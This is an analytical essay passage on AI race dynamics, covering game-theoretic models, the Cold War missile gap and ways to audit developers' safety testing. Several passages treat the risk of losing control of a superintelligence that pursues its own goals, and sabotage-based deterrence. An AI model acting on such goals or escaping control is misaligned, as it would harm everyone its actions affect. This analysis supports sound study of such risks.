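Intensity therefore favors the strategy it damages less, but it changes the choice only if the difference in damage is larger than the other strategy's original lead. If alignment mostly holds up, an intense race lowers prevention by 0.5 and alignment by 0.05. The difference of 0.45 is larger than prevention's lead of 0.3, so alignment overtakes it. If alignment instead falls from 0.3 to 0.05, the difference is only 0.25, and prevention stays ahead by a smaller margin. Someone who argues that the race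 is too intense for prevention also has to show that alignment would hold up better.

For simplicity, the example makes the observer choose one strategy. In practice people can pursue both, and a delay would give alignment researchers more time. But money, staff and political attention are limited, so the comparison still affects where additional effort should go.

### Which strategy an intense race would damage more

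Prevention would probably suffer more than alignment, because a lasting ban needs the agreement of every state that could build superintelligence, and states in an intense race would be reluctant to admit each other's inspectors. Alignment might need only one careful developer that is ahead of the rest.

Alignment research may also benefit from faster progress in AI. *Against racing to AGI* sets out this argument fairly. Researchers may need to study very capable systems, because results from weaker ones may not carry over, and capable systems could do some of the research themselves. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety at the critical moment.

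But in a close race, the leading country has little lead to give up for safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with almost no advantage takes almost no precautions. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, which would leave little room to slow down.

Rendall and colleagues expect a race to shorten the time available for alignment research, draw money and people away from it, and make it harder for the United States and China to collaborate on it. They also point out that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone. In 2023, OpenAI set up a team to align superintelligence and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured. It disbanded the team in 2024, reportedly without keeping the promise. This shows how easily a company can take resources away from alignment,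 but it doesn't show that OpenAI did so because of a rival.

Prevention might also be more feasible between hostile states than it seems. *Against racing to AGI* discusses a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and others for "mutually assured AI malfunction", in which states deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close. This relies on fear of a rival instead of trust. But it could escalate to missile strikes on data centers, and it would probably be temporary, since better algorithms will eventually make enormous data centers unnecessary.

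An intense race probably damages both prevention and alignment badly. Alignment is most likely to still work if one careful developer has a clear lead. If several developers are level, the case for switching from prevention to alignment is much weaker. An observer therefore needs to know who is ahead and by how much, as well as how intense the race is.

### What each mistake would cost

In the first case, where alignment survives an intense race, an observer who chooses alignment when the race is actually mild has a 0.3 chance of success instead of 0.6. An observer who chooses prevention when the race is intense has a 0.1 chance instead of 0.25. Overestimating the race lowers the chance of success by 0.3, and underestimating it lowers the chance by 0.15, so the observer should be at least two-thirds sure that the race is intense before switching to alignment (0.3 / (0.3 + 0.15) = 2/3).

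Other losses would change this threshold. Suppose a country that holds back while its rival races also risks falling under the rival's control, and this risk adds 0.45 to the cost of underestimating the race. Overestimating the race then costs 0.3 and underestimating it costs 0.6, so the country should switch once it is one-third sure that its rival is racing.

*Against racing to AGI* gives reasons to think this extra harm is smaller than many people fear. To dominate everyone else, the winner would need a large lead, and leads are hard to keep. AI companies are generally thought to have reached the second or third of five levels of cybersecurity, and only the highest would stop the best-resourced state hackers. A country that had fallen behind could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centers. These arguments are weaker if AI improves itself very quickly, but that would also make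 it more likely that nobody, including the winner, controls the result.

A government that wrongly believes it is in a race may never find out, because its own racing can lead its rival to race as well. Wrongly expecting an agreement may be easier to correct, because the government will find out when its rival refuses inspections, although by then it may have lost valuable time.

### How belief in a race can start one

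Whether a false belief can start a race depends on what each side would gain by racing alone. *Against racing to AGI* says supporters of racing treat the situation like a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that it is better described as a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does. The table uses the first paper's payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma and invented payoffs for the assurance game.

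| What happens | Payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in the assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 2 |
| Both states race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the other state races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It will race whether it thinks its rival is 10% or 90% likely to race, so talk of a race doesn't change its choice.

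In the assurance game, a state gets 1 more from holding back than from racing if its rival holds back, and 1 less if its rival races. It should therefore hold back if it thinks the rival is less than 50% likely to race. Suppose two governments each put the probability at 40%. Both expect 1.8 from holding back and 1.6 from racing, so both hold back. Then both read the same exaggerated report and raise their estimates to 60%. Now they expect 1.2 from holding back and 1.4 from racing. Both race, so each gets 1 instead of 3, and a later observer will think the report was accurate.

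*Against racing to AGI* also proposes its own payoffs, in which racing alone is worth 3 instead of 4 and mutual racing is worth 1 instead of 2. It concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these numbers, racing never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the rival races, so a state with even a slight doubt that its rival will hold back would race. Trust could change that choice only if racing alone were strictly worse than mutual restraint, as it is in *The Manhattan Trap*. The paper cautions against putting much weight on its exact numbers, and it claims more confidently that racing changes what rivals believe about their incentives than that it changes the incentives themselves.

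*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* shows how the game itself can change. Its model has two states, each of which either pauses or races. The outcome depends on how far apart they are, how much the winner gains, how bad a loss of control would be, and how uncertain they are about what it takes to build superintelligence. The paper finds four situations, which it calls worlds:

- In Safe Harmony, a loss of control would be so costly that both states pause.
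- In Preemption, both race because each fears the other's advantage more than a catastrophe.
- In Trust, both would prefer a mutual pause, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses, and the other state races to overtake it.

A false belief about the rival's plans can start a race only in the world of Trust, but a false belief about the rival's progress could also do harm. Preemption is most common when the two states are nearly level, so a false report that the rival has caught up could convince the leading state that it is in the world of Preemption, where a promise of restraint would not reassure it.

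The choice of strategy also depends on how dangerous each side believes the technology to be. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, two players who both chose Unsafe earned more in a single round than two who both chose Safe. Over the whole game, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding a setback, which is about 27 if the risk of a setback is 60%. If the risk were below about 13%, the Unsafe pair would do better and there would be no dilemma. Two states that agreed about each other's intentions could therefore still race because they both thought the technology was fairly safe.

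*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration instead of a race. Such descriptions might well help in an assurance game, where expectations decide the outcome, but in a prisoner's dilemma the two sides would also need inspections or penalties.

### The missile gap

The false American belief in a missile gap with the Soviet Union shows how such an error can build up. The CIA drafted its first national estimate of Soviet guided missiles in 1954, but American officials did not begin to worry about being overtaken until 1957, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975). That August the Soviet news agency TASS announced the successful flight of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik.

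The missile test was real, but the United States knew very little about how many missiles would follow. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* attributes the missile gap to Soviet secrecy, limited American intelligence, biased analysis, deceptive Soviet announcements and the success of the tests. Because foreigners could not visit most of the Soviet Union, analysts estimated what Soviet factories could build. In August 1958 they concluded that the country was capable of having 100 operational ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. This estimate of capacity was easy to mistake for a forecast.

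The 1960 figures in the table come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a memorandum from May 1961. The later figures come from a September 1961 intelligence estimate, available as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Who made the estimate | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch in mid-1961 | In mid-1963 |
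|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |

The Air Force, which would fly the new bombers and operate most of the new missiles, gave the highest figures. The Army and Navy competed with it for money and gave the lowest. Someone who knew only how each service stood to gain could have predicted this order. Analysts with little evidence can sincerely settle on the number that suits their employer, so the order doesn't prove that anyone lied.

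Politicians also gained. John F. Kennedy used the gap to attack the Eisenhower administration in his 1960 presidential campaign. Robert McNamara, later his secretary of defense, said Kennedy had received the Air Force's figures from Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force. Newspapers also published leaked accounts of the intelligence debate, so many of the public warnings were based on the same few estimates.

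Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted the Soviet Union to look stronger than it was. The US Air Force was his enemy, but it also gained from exaggerated claims of Soviet strength. An observer would have been wrong to treat their agreement as confirmation on the grounds that enemies rarely help each other.

American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding a large missile force. Eisenhower would not publish this evidence because the flights were secret, and people who believed in the missile gap could also reply that the missiles were in places the planes had not flown over. Broader coverage, mainly from the new Corona satellites, settled the question. By September 1961, analysts thought they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. Their estimate assumed eight launchers per complex for new construction,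 so a force of 200 would have needed 25 complexes. Analysts should have found about 12 of them, but they had found five confirmed or possible ones.

The Air Force still disagreed, and its estimate of about 50 appears in a footnote. A later estimate from the State Department's records puts the first generation of Soviet ICBMs at four launchers in one complex.

The same evidence that lowered the ICBM estimate confirmed that the Soviet Union had about 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. Americans were right that the Soviet threat was serious, even though they had overestimated the number of ICBMs.

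By then the fear had affected policy. Bird and Bird report that the United States had started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once after the Soviet successes of 1957. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) concluded that intelligence estimates had contributed to the crisis but had not caused it. It put more of the blame on how the Soviet successes affected analysts, politicians and the public. The CIA had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the successes were real and would have alarmed people even if the estimates had been better.

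It is less clear that the false gap created a real race. American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have 205 to 235 operational ICBM launchers by mid-1964, and it may have built some of them in response to the American programs. But the 1961 estimate dates the Soviet decision to concentrate on second-generation missiles to about 1958, before much of the American expansion. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) found no sign that the Soviets were trying even to match American numbers, although they were unwilling to accept inferiority.

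### Where the comparison with AI fails

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Kreps, Brundage and colleagues disagree about whether speed or secrecy is the greater danger in AI. Analysts could settle the argument about missiles by counting launchers, but Kreps points out that AI has no such visible indicator. Much of the progress is in code, data and private computing clusters.

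Correcting the missile estimate took about four years. That was soon enough to affect later American plans, because missiles took years to build and deploy. An AI developer might gain or lose a lead in months, so a correction that slow could come after governments had chosen a strategy.

Overreacting also carries a different danger with AI, because a country that rushes to build superintelligence against an imaginary rival could lose control of the system even if no enemy acts. A surplus missile costs money and may frighten the other side, but it does not pursue goals of its own. In this respect, comparing an AI race to the missile gap probably understates the danger of overestimating the race.

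People can also wrongly conclude from the missile gap that every alarm about a rival is false. If they remember only the gaps that turned out to be imaginary, they will underestimate the real ones. The history is better evidence about how institutions exaggerate than about whether anyone is racing to superintelligence now.

### When people know they are being watched

An indicator becomes less reliable when the people it describes start trying to influence it. In 1955 the Soviet air force used an air show to make its fleet of long-range bombers look larger than it was. The following year, a U-2 photographed a base that held the entire fleet, and American analysts assumed that other bases had just as many bombers. Both raised the American estimate, although the parked bombers probably weren't meant to mislead anyone.

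Hiding capabilities can do as much damage as displaying them. The CIA complained that the Soviets knew how much it wanted information about their missiles and did everything they could to withhold it. AI developers could be tempted to hide or display their own capabilities.

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that 60% of racing developers and 15% of others schedule less than two weeks of safety testing. If the odds start even, a short schedule raises the probability that a developer is racing to 80%, and a longer one lowers it to 32%. A newspaper then starts ranking developers by the length of their schedules. Two-thirds of the racing developers with short schedules lengthen them on paper without running more tests, which makes the published ranking look much better without improving safety. Only 20% of racing developers now have a short schedule, so a short schedule raises the probability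 to just 57%, and a longer one lowers it only to 48%.

The ranking would have worked better if developers could improve their position only by doing more testing. A ranking based on the access time that outside evaluators report would come closer to this, because a developer that wanted to look careful would have to give them more time. The evaluators would get that time even if the developer cared only about appearances.

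Unannounced checks are also hard to prepare for. A developer that moves safety staff to product work for ten weeks can move them back for a scheduled inspection. If inspectors instead had a one-in-ten chance of visiting each week, they would have a 65% chance of catching the transfer.

Records from before a rival's launch would be especially useful. A developer could give an auditor a sealed test plan and a provisional launch date months in advance. If a competitor then released a model and the developer cut its tests, the auditor could compare the plan with the tests the developer actually ran. Developers might respond by submitting very short plans from the start, but the auditor could compare those plans with the testing done for their earlier releases.

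Kreps suggests tracking computing power, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use. These measures could reveal a large secret training run, which would make an agreement to prevent superintelligence easier to enforce. But like capital spending, they would provide little evidence of how intense the race is.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the same collection, doubt that traditional arms control would work for AI, because civilian and military systems are so similar that inspectors would have to look deep into both economic and military secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies agree on watermarks, special hardware or other features that would identify military systems. That might keep a government from mistaking a rival's commercial project for a weapons program, which is one way a false belief in a race could start.

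Estimates of the race also need to disclose disagreements and sources. The 1961 missile estimate recorded the Air Force's disagreement separately and by name, so readers could see which institution wanted a higher number. Public assessments of an AI race could also name who disagrees and identify the original evidence for each claim, so that readers could tell whether several assessments rely on the same source.

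More disclosure is not always safer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites a finding by Armstrong and colleagues that teams may take fewer precautions when they know too much about each other's progress. Kreps, by contrast, expects visible progress to prevent miscalculation. A developer can avoid much of the risk that Armstrong and colleagues describe by publishing the details of its testing but not how capable its next model is.
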